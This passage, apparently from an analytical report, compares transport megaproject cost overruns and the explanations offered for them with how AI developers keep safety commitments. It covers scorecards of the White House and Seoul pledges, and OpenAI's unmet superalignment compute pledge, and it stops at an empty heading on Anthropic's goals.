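Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argue by elimination, beginning with technical error, meaning poor data, crude methods and the difficulty of prediction. Such errors should fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve. Neither happened, so they reject this explanation. They grant that a planner can't know which problem will affect a particular tunnel, but the planner can know from earlier tunnels that some problem probably will, and can budget for it.

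Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl reject optimism as the main cause of the errors, although it would explain why they run in one direction. Their reason is that people learn from experience. A novice might sincerely underestimate the cost of a first bridge, but they think a whole profession is unlikely to make the same sincere mistake for 70 years.

The remaining explanation is deliberate underestimation. Engineers and builders earn money if a project goes ahead, cities compete for limited national grants, and politicians like to open new projects. The penalties for a low estimate are weak. The error has persisted, as one would expect if promoters had learned long ago that low estimates get projects approved. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl conclude that lying best explains the record, but add that this is not final proof, which would require questioning forecasters on many projects about their intentions.

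This argument overlooks the way projects are selected. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that honest forecasts will disappoint on average if officials approve the projects that look best on paper. Suppose a ministry is considering three equally useful railways, each of which would really cost 100. Honest engineers estimate the three costs, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 21.5. If the ministry builds the railway with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be too low in 87.5 per cent of cases, and the average overrun will be about 28 per cent. These figures almost exactly match the real data, even though nobody in the example has lied or been optimistic.

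The example shows only that selection could be enough to explain the overruns. Its overruns vary somewhat less than the real ones, and nobody knows how many serious rivals a typical project in the sample had. Real projects also differ in their benefits, and politicians often choose projects for reasons that have little to do with the estimates. However, Eliasson and Fosgerau give examples from a project database that suggest the effect may be substantial.

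Selection also explains why the error persists. An engineer who estimates many projects, most of which never get built, may be right on average and have nothing to correct, while the public sees only the projects that went ahead. Even Flyvbjerg (2007) described a very similar effect in *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, his inaugural lecture at Delft. He called the approval process an "inverted Darwinism" in which the projects that look best on paper survive, and these tend to have the largest underestimates. He blamed promoters who deliberately skew their figures, but selection would have the same effect if the errors were honest.

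So the statistics establish that the estimates behind these decisions were much too low and stayed that way. They can't establish why.

### Two models of a bad forecast

By 2009 the accusation had become less sweeping. Flyvbjerg and colleagues set out two models, delusion and deception, and treated them as complementary.

Besides the inside view, the delusion model includes anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to whatever number comes up first. In one experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. In a large project, the plan acts as the anchor. Managers know that something may go wrong, so they add a contingency fund, but they add too little, and later estimates stay too close to the original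 one.

A RAND Corporation study examined 44 "pioneer" chemical plants, which used new processes and belonged to companies such as 3M, du Pont and Texaco. The plants cost more than twice as much as first estimated at the research stage, before the decision to build, and managers' estimates were still too low at every later stage. A year after start-up, about half of the plants were producing less than 75 per cent of their designed output. The companies were spending their own money, so they had less reason to deceive anyone about the cost than a city applying for a grant, although managers inside a company do compete for its capital. The same companies forecast ordinary plants more accurately. Much AI safety work is new in the same way, which would be a reason to expect large errors even from a developer with no wish to mislead.

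In the deception model, a principal relies on an agent to act on their behalf, and trouble arises when the agent knows more and wants something different. A tunnel under a city involves several such relationships. Taxpayers rely on the state government to spend their money well, the state relies on the local government to propose good projects, and the local government relies on planners and contractors to tell it what the tunnel will cost. At each level, the people with better information usually gain if the project goes ahead. They may also have moved on before anyone finds out whether they were right, since a term of office lasts about four years and a large project commonly takes ten to fifteen years from first planning to opening. A cautious funder gives applicants a further reason to play down the risks.

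Which model should dominate depends on how easily forecasters can learn and whether they gain from accuracy. The examples below come from Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

| | Frequent, clear feedback | Rare or unclear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster gains from accuracy | Small errors (weather forecasts) | Delusion (new businesses) |
| Forecaster gains from a rosy forecast | Deception (release dates for computer games) | Both, with the largest errors (one-off concert halls and stadiums) |

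Founders' excessive optimism about new businesses counts as delusion rather than lying, because most founders own their companies and would mainly be deceiving themselves. A third of entrepreneurs consider their success certain, though more than 80 per cent of such ventures fail.

This scheme weakens the earlier argument from learning. If good feedback requires frequent, similar decisions with quick results, railway planners get very little, since one planner may see only a few projects through from estimate to opening. A profession could then remain sincerely too optimistic for a long time. The scheme also does not measure anyone's incentives. Flyvbjerg and colleagues place each kind of project in it by judgement, and say the two causes are often hard to separate in practice.

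The best evidence for the scheme is the contrast between rail projects, which compete for grants, and American roads, where much of the money comes as a lump sum that a highway agency divides up itself. Rail cost overruns were more than twice as large, and only the rail traffic forecasts were badly biased. But rail projects are also rarer and more complicated, so their planners have less chance to learn. Selection also fits the contrast, because it too requires projects to compete. Road costs still overran by a fifth on average, so competition for grants can't be the only cause of overruns.

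### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

Two construction researchers, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), attacked the whole line of work in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. They criticised the 2002 study's method, analysis and conclusions, and compared its authors to Machiavelli. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and twelve colleagues (2018) replied in an equally bad temper in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, accusing the two critics of "statistical ineptitude". The journal had invited the reply and accepted it on the day it arrived, so it probably had little refereeing.

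The most useful part of the dispute is about which budget to measure overruns against. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that the budget at the decision to build is too early and exaggerates the overrun. They preferred the budget at the signing of the contract, when the design is more detailed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that each baseline answers a different question. Comparing the final cost with the contract price shows how well the contractor kept to the agreed budget, while comparing it with the earlier figure shows whether the people who approved the project knew what it would cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right about this, because an accurate estimate made a few years after a government has committed itself to a railway can't inform that decision.

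Safety promises involve the same choice of baseline. A developer that revises a promise and then keeps the revised version has a perfect record measured against the revision, but someone who joined the company because of the original promise would measure from the day they accepted the job.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also questioned whether most projects overrun, citing a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, that most Australian projects come in close to their announced cost. The reply seriously weakens this evidence, because the think tank had no early cost figures for 68 per cent of its projects and assumed that none of them had overrun at that stage. It also removed 56 of the 542 projects in its main database as outliers, because their overruns exceeded the highest in a smaller set that its staff had compiled. In that smaller set of 51 projects, 65 per cent had overrun,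 by an average of 52 per cent. Love had earlier found overruns, measured from the contract, in 55 of 58 Australian projects.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui calculated that the study needed 383 projects, but it had only 258. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the required sample size hardly depends on how many projects exist in the world, and that later collections of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results. This answers the objection about sample size, but projects with available data may still be unusual, and a larger collection made in the same way would share any bias.

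The two sides also disagree about scope changes, meaning additions and alterations after approval. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui regard these, along with complexity, as the main causes of overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes raise costs but deny that they are the root cause, because planners know from experience to expect such changes and still allow too little for them. Some promoters deliberately leave out an obvious need, such as a safety feature, and add it after approval, a practice the 2002 study calls "salami tactics".

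If scope grows on nearly every project, a competent forecast should allow for it, and leaving it out is a bias whatever the motive. But some additions improve the project. The planners of the Blue Line, a light railway in Los Angeles, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so the extra money paid for a better railway than the one in the original budget. Counting every such increase as an underestimate makes the theory true almost by definition. Revisions to a developer's safety framework need the same scrutiny, since a change may improve the protection or only make it cheaper.

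Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the choice between error and lying a "false dichotomy". Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the two could not occur together, and pointed to their description of delusion and deception as complementary. That is a fair account of their 2009 article, but their 2002 study said that error could not explain the underestimates and rejected optimism as a primary cause. By 2018 their preferred explanation was human bias, "psychological and political", which includes the sincere optimism that the 2002 study had dismissed. They had in effect accepted the critics' point, though they did not concede it in their reply.

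The reply also repeated the argument that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had answered five years earlier. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui went too far in claiming that no evidence supports delusion or deception as explanations, because some planners have admitted to deception.

A second exchange changed little. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy as an explanation of overruns rests on "methodological artifacts", and Flyvbjerg and colleagues published a three-page reply. The 2002 study's description of the errors still stands, but its explanation needs other evidence to support it.

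### What planners have admitted

Martin Wachs, who got American transport planners to admit that they had "cooked" forecasts, described a planner who reluctantly and repeatedly lowered a project's cost figures and raised its passenger figures to satisfy a local politician who wanted a federal grant. The finished project cost more and carried fewer people than the published estimates. When reporters asked why, the politician blamed his staff for their forecasts. Wachs believed that such abuse was "nearly universal", but his sample was too small to show this.

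Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi later interviewed officials, planners and consultants who had worked on large British transport projects. "You will often as a planner know the real costs", one said, adding that the bad news was hard to pass on because high costs reduced the chance of national funding. Another described approval as a test and said, "You are in, when you are in." A manager said that most decent consultants would reject an obviously bad project, but that many had an incentive to keep a borderline one alive.

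Flyvbjerg concluded from these interviews that low estimates are not honest mistakes when political pressure is high. The interviews do show that some planners knew their figures were too low. They can't show how common this was, because people willing to discuss the subject may not be typical. Interviewees may also remember their private doubts as stronger than they were, or prefer to look cynical rather than incompetent. The British study is not wholly independent of the American one, since Wachs had supervised Flyvbjerg's doctoral work.

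Flyvbjerg and colleagues surveyed the stated causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" appeared as a main cause for 25 per cent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. This is probably an undercount, because few people volunteer that they or their colleagues lied. But about nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, so unless the undercount is enormous, something besides deliberate slanting must explain many of them.

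Researchers outside Flyvbjerg's group found a similar mixture. In *Forecasting inaccuracies*, Naess, Andersen and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed people involved in traffic forecasting. They found signs of technical problems, manipulation and, to a lesser extent, optimism bias. Unexpected events also made some forecasts inaccurate. Interviews are much better at detecting lies than optimism bias, because people who are sincerely too optimistic don't know it and so can't report it. The study may therefore understate optimism bias.

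Some of Wachs's interviewees said they had kept estimates low for a more respectable reason, which was to save public money, believing that contractors spend whatever is in the budget. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl call this a "noble lie" and reject it, because a false estimate can lead a government to build a worse project instead of a better one. Managers set tight targets to make people work faster, and an AI developer might choose an early date for a safety project for the same reason. This need not deceive anyone inside the company, but if the company publishes the date as what it expects to achieve, outsiders will mistake the target for a forecast.

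### Promoters, contractors and developers

The figures from 2002 measure the error in estimates that promoters (the cities, ministries and companies that want a project built) make before the decision to build. Contractors usually bid after that decision, so the average overrun of 28 per cent doesn't measure the error in their bids. It therefore doesn't measure the winner's curse, which affects the contractor's price in an auction, although a similar selection effect may operate when a government chooses among promoters.

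Contractors may also bid low in the hope of recovering the money later. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this the "winner's blessing", because experienced builders know that the client will almost certainly enlarge the project. It works only if the contract allows extra payment. A promoter doesn't need such a clause, because once construction is far enough along, stopping looks worse than paying more. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, wanted the Sydney Opera House built, so he announced a low budget and started construction before an election. He told his people to make so much progress that no successor could stop it. The building cost 1,400 per cent more than the announced budget. According to the architect's son, the real budget was eight times the announced one, and the building cost about 100 per cent more than that. If he is right, the overrun was 1,400 per cent rather than about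 100 because the announced budget was deliberately low, and the remaining 100 per cent was ordinary error.

An AI developer's safety promise resembles a promoter's estimate more than a contractor's bid. A contractor prices a specification that someone else has written, but a developer decides for itself what to promise, and usually no contract fixes the price or the date. A contractor also wins only the job it bid for, whereas a developer, like a promoter, wins support for a larger enterprise that includes the promised work. A safety promise written into a contract to supply a government department would be much closer to a bid.

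In one respect the developer is more like a contractor, because it must do the work and pay for it. If it underestimates the cost of securing its models, it has to find the money itself or drop the promise, whereas a city that underestimates the cost of a railway may leave most of the bill to the national government. The developer therefore has some reason to estimate carefully, unless it expects to drop the promise easily.

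The closest precedent may be Eurotunnel, the private company that promoted the Channel Tunnel and raised the money for it. When it sold shares to the public in 1987, its prospectus described the techniques as well proven and suggested that 10 per cent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. The share price more than tripled in the year and a half before the overruns became known, so investors who sold early profited greatly from the badly wrong forecast. The price then fell by two-thirds, and by another two-thirds when revenue was also lower than expected.

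Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl treat the prospectus as deceptive because it presented a best case as the expected one. They don't show that the directors disbelieved it, and one could not tell a sincere board from a dishonest one by the public record alone. In Wachs's cases, the evidence of lying came from the planners who had made the original estimates, before their superiors asked for more favorable ones. At an AI developer, the corresponding people would be the researchers and engineers whom executives asked how long a safeguard would take.

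## Scorecards of how far developers keep their commitments

Nobody has compiled a record for AI developers comparable to the one covering 258 finished transport projects. The nearest substitutes are scorecards, in which outsiders compare what companies have published with what they promised or with what the scorers think a careful company would do.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who found flaws, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

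*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the commitments on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

Wang and colleagues got these figures by breaking the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. One item comes from a promise about "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point if it had published something showing that it did this. Rules about access to code or data did not count. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir passed. Anthropic failed because its safety framework described tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to the weights. The zero means only that the researchers found no adequate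 statement, and Anthropic may well have restricted access anyway.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 76 per cent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. All four researchers settled the remaining cases by discussion and blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
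|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to show that content is AI-made | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The study's summary gives a lower figure for model weights, 17 per cent, with eleven companies at zero. The figures differ because the detailed tables give Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among the companies that scored zero. If the tables are right, ten companies scored zero and the overall average rises to 53 per cent, but protecting weights still comes last.

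The high score for watermarking is mostly an artefact of the scoring. Companies whose main model produced no images or sound got these points automatically, since they had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking items, the overall average would be 47 per cent.

### The AI Safety Index

The White House study covers a single point in time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, appears about twice a year, but it grades safety practices in general and not only promises. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI.

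For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and whistleblower protection. They also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

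| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

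The existential safety grade covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including its strategy for keeping such systems under control. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher than the others mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, so these grades partly reflect the state of the science, and a company could keep all its promises and still get a D.

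Of the eight companies in both editions, four got a lower grade, three got the same grade and one, Meta, improved. OpenAI's drop means little, because it scored 2.28 and a C+ requires 2.3. (One passage of the Index still calls its grade a C+.) The drops for xAI and DeepSeek are more substantial, since a D requires at least 1.0. But the two sets of grades are not strictly comparable, because the Future of Life Institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer had joined the panel. For the first time, xAI also did not return the questionnaire, and returning it is one of the indicators. Overall, the grades show no general improvement and are only weak evidence of decline.

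### The Seoul deadline

Neither scorecard measures lateness, but the Seoul agreement is more useful for judging it because it set a deadline. In the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the original sixteen signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a finished framework by early 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that joined the agreement after the summit, had also published one. xAI had only a draft.

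The other eight of the twenty signatories did not produce what they had promised. Late in 2025, METR still listed 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight failures, including all three Chinese signatories, but the other five were not Chinese. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

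xAI is the only signatory known to have finished late. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes. The company then set itself a new date, May 10, and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The full framework from xAI (2025) has the date August 20. So xAI had given itself 89 days after the Paris deadline and took 191.

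The delay made xAI's promise easier to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that the draft contained specific capability thresholds that the final version left out. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. The timing is consistent with deliberate overpromising but doesn't prove it, and the final framework still has some numerical thresholds.

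Nine of the sixteen signatories finished a framework, a far better record than that of the transport projects, only one in seven of which kept to its budget. But a framework is much easier to deliver than a railway, and each company decided what to put in its own. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten of the original sixteen had fallen short on at least one part of the agreement. Only seven lacked a finished framework, so at least three of the nine that had one, including Meta, must have fallen short on its contents. The group's highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

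Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the contents of the twelve frameworks in much more detail. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for commitments worded "may consider" than for those worded "will". Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework that preceded a major rewrite in February 2026.

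The standard was deliberately high, and young industries seldom have the procedures of old ones. Comparing the companies with one another sets a lower standard. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The Seoul signatories had also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, yet every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* uses the easier test of whether a framework contains any capability thresholds, and nine of the twelve do.

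### Vague promises, costly promises and competition

If developers promise as bidders do, vague promises should be easier to keep than exact ones. Four of the White House items are especially vague: supporting trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Companies averaged 55 per cent on these and 46 per cent on the rest, excluding watermarking. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and it depends heavily on how the researchers filled in the missing detail. Twelve companies got the point for safety research, but only two got the point for trust and safety teams, for which Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that a team had resources or authority.

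For other vague items, the scorers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point on protecting children for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A stricter scorer could have denied Meta the point. In this sense a vague promise is less likely to be broken, because someone must first decide what would count as breaking it.

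Companies kept some precisely worded promises far more often than others. All sixteen published what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations, and only five published the results of attacks on their own models. Reporting a model's abilities advertises it in a way that reporting its dangers mostly doesn't, so whether companies keep a promise seems to depend at least as much on the commercial value of keeping it as on its wording.

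Cost explains some of the pattern. Protecting weights against skilled thieves is probably among the most expensive of the eight commitments, and it has the lowest score. Companies also have the best reason for secrecy here, because a detailed account of their defences could help an attacker. Some signatories, moreover, hardly develop models of their own. The commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws is a better test of whether companies keep their commitments. Such schemes are fairly cheap, and companies need to advertise them to attract outsiders, yet the average score was only 34 per cent. Few companies can have been surprised by the cost of a bounty, so the low score looks more like neglect than an honest underestimate of the cost.

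The results for competition appear to contradict the bidding comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They averaged 74 per cent on the White House commitments, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Each member earned two points for sharing information just by belonging to the Forum, but without those two items the averages are still 73 and 42 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete fiercely with one another, also lead the AI Safety Index.

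Besides facing different competition, these companies have more money and larger safety teams than the others, and they had more influence over what counted as a reasonable commitment. No scorecard measures competitive pressure, which may be greater on a company that is trying to catch up, as xAI was, than on one that is ahead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. A test would need to follow the same companies through periods of weaker and stronger competition. Two editions of the AI Safety Index are not enough for that, and their indicators and panels differ slightly.

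The pattern fits the theory of bidders with little to lose somewhat better, since Mistral, which lacks a strong reputation for safety, seems to have suffered very little for ignoring the Seoul deadline. But this reasoning is partly circular, because companies gain a reputation for safety by doing what earns points on these scorecards.

Two of the tests for optimism can't work with these data. A lopsided record of shortfalls isn't evidence of bias here, because no company can score more than 100 per cent, whereas a builder can finish under budget. The average will fall short unless every company succeeds completely. The winner's curse can't be detected either, because it requires some companies to promise more than others, and all the signatories of each agreement made essentially the same promises. Selection could have affected only the decision to sign. A developer that thought the work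 would be easy had less reason to refuse, and some developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul agreement.

### What a low score can mean

The White House score of 52 per cent could be much lower than the share of promises that companies kept, because the researchers counted silence as failure and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their conduct. The score could also be too high, because the researchers took the companies' statements at face value, even though they found reasons to doubt some of them. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme as evidence that it had kept its word, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

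A high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything. Anthropic had published a safety framework eight months before it promised one at Seoul. A promise to do something already done involves no forecast, so keeping it doesn't show whether the company estimates difficult work accurately. Scorecards mix such promises with difficult ones, which makes companies look better at forecasting than they are.

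The scorers' own views also affect the results. One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, so a company that sincerely thinks such a ban is a mistake loses credit. SaferAI, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third in SaferAI's ranking. Stelling and colleagues place Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute places it well behind, largely because they grade only written commitments and the institute also considers research and conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three scorecards, so at least that result doesn't depend on one group's opinions.

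None of this evidence shows what a company expected when it made its promise. Mistral may have intended to write a framework and never found the time, or it may have signed without intending to write one. xAI's second deadline is the closest thing to a recorded forecast, because xAI set it itself. xAI planned 89 days for the work and took 191, which looks like the planning fallacy, but the delay could also have happened because nobody at xAI started before July.

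Scorecards may also encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They grade frameworks as written, so a detailed promise earns a good score as soon as the company publishes it, whether or not the company keeps it, while a developer that promises little and does all of it will score badly. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and risks, although it had committed to sharing such results.

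## Dated and funded safety goals compared with what happened

Scorecards show whether a company did something, but seldom what it expected to do or by when. If a promise includes an amount or a date, outsiders can compare it with the result. Two cases are unusually well documented: OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power, and the dated goals Anthropic has published since February 2026.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

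In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 5, 2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution, and it thought such systems could arrive within the decade. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, would lead the team. They planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

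OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, and promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on the work during that period. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success was uncertain, but it did not hedge the compute promise. Research can fail for unforeseen reasons, but OpenAI had already secured the compute and only had to allocate it, so the compute promise was a forecast of its own priorities.

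The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, and Leike resigned two days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time". OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

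*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. All six spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

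One of the six said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could not break its promise before July 2027.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a more exact figure in their *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* quotes the relevant passages. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

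This figure is not directly comparable with the promise. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, whereas the 1 to 2 per cent seems to be a share of all the compute it had while the team existed, which was presumably more. If the total had doubled, 2 per cent of it would equal 4 per cent of the original amount, not far below an even 5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent, the team would have had 2 per cent of the original amount, less than half of its yearly share. On a lenient reading, then, OpenAI was behind schedule but had not clearly broken its promise. However, old chips are worth less than new ones, and a company that means to catch up doesn't usually refuse requests for more compute.

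### OpenAI's defence

In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety work across the company, not for a single team. Altman repeated the commitment on social media the day after Kwon's reply (NDTV, 2024).

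The original announcement partly supports Kwon. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many other teams to contribute. However, it pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, and it described the team's work as additional to its existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts that product work towards the 20 per cent, it is keeping an easier promise than the one it made. Kwon's letter also gave the period as "multiple years" instead of four.

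OpenAI may have had good reasons to change course. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike's criticism by arguing for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less theory about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in moving the researchers into OpenAI's wider research division, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Even if the move was an improvement, it doesn't explain why the researchers had been short of compute beforehand.

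### What the leaders expected when they promised

Leike seems to have believed in the pledge. In July 2023 he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023). He later told Farrow and Marantz that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". This shows that OpenAI benefited from the promise long before it had to deliver most of the compute, though not that anyone designed the pledge to retain staff.

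The most damaging evidence is a remark by Murati. According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to her about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she already thought so in July 2023, one of OpenAI's most senior executives expected the company to break a promise it was using to recruit people. But she may have reached that view later. She had also helped refuse the team's requests, which gave her a motive to call the promise unrealistic, and her opinion doesn't show what Altman believed.

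Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. If that account is right, the promise could have been sincere but depended too much on one person's standing. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would suggest that OpenAI never seriously tried to keep its promise.

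Several of these people later testified under oath in a lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs its rival xAI, brought the suit, which went to trial in spring 2026. Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she also said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher whose team OpenAI closed in 2024, testified that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed.

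This testimony is about Altman's candour and OpenAI's culture. Someone who misled a colleague about a safety review might still have meant to provide the compute. Sutskever's testimony is more suggestive, because he said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board fired Altman. He therefore probably already had those concerns when he signed the announcement, and may have hoped that a public promise would be harder for Altman to drop. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the trial ended with an advisory jury siding with OpenAI and the judge dismissing Musk's claims. The outcome didn't depend on the compute pledge.

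OpenAI knew how much compute it had in July 2023, so it can't have been mistaken about the size of what it was promising. It could still have underestimated how much its product teams would want the same chips a few months later, an optimism bias about its own future willpower. Murati's remark is evidence of deliberate overpromising instead, but it is a second-hand report of a private conversation. By 2026, Altman's enthusiasm for AI safety had faded. Tech Brew reported that he told *The New Yorker* he felt out of tune with much of the traditional work in the field, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

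### Anthropic's dated goals

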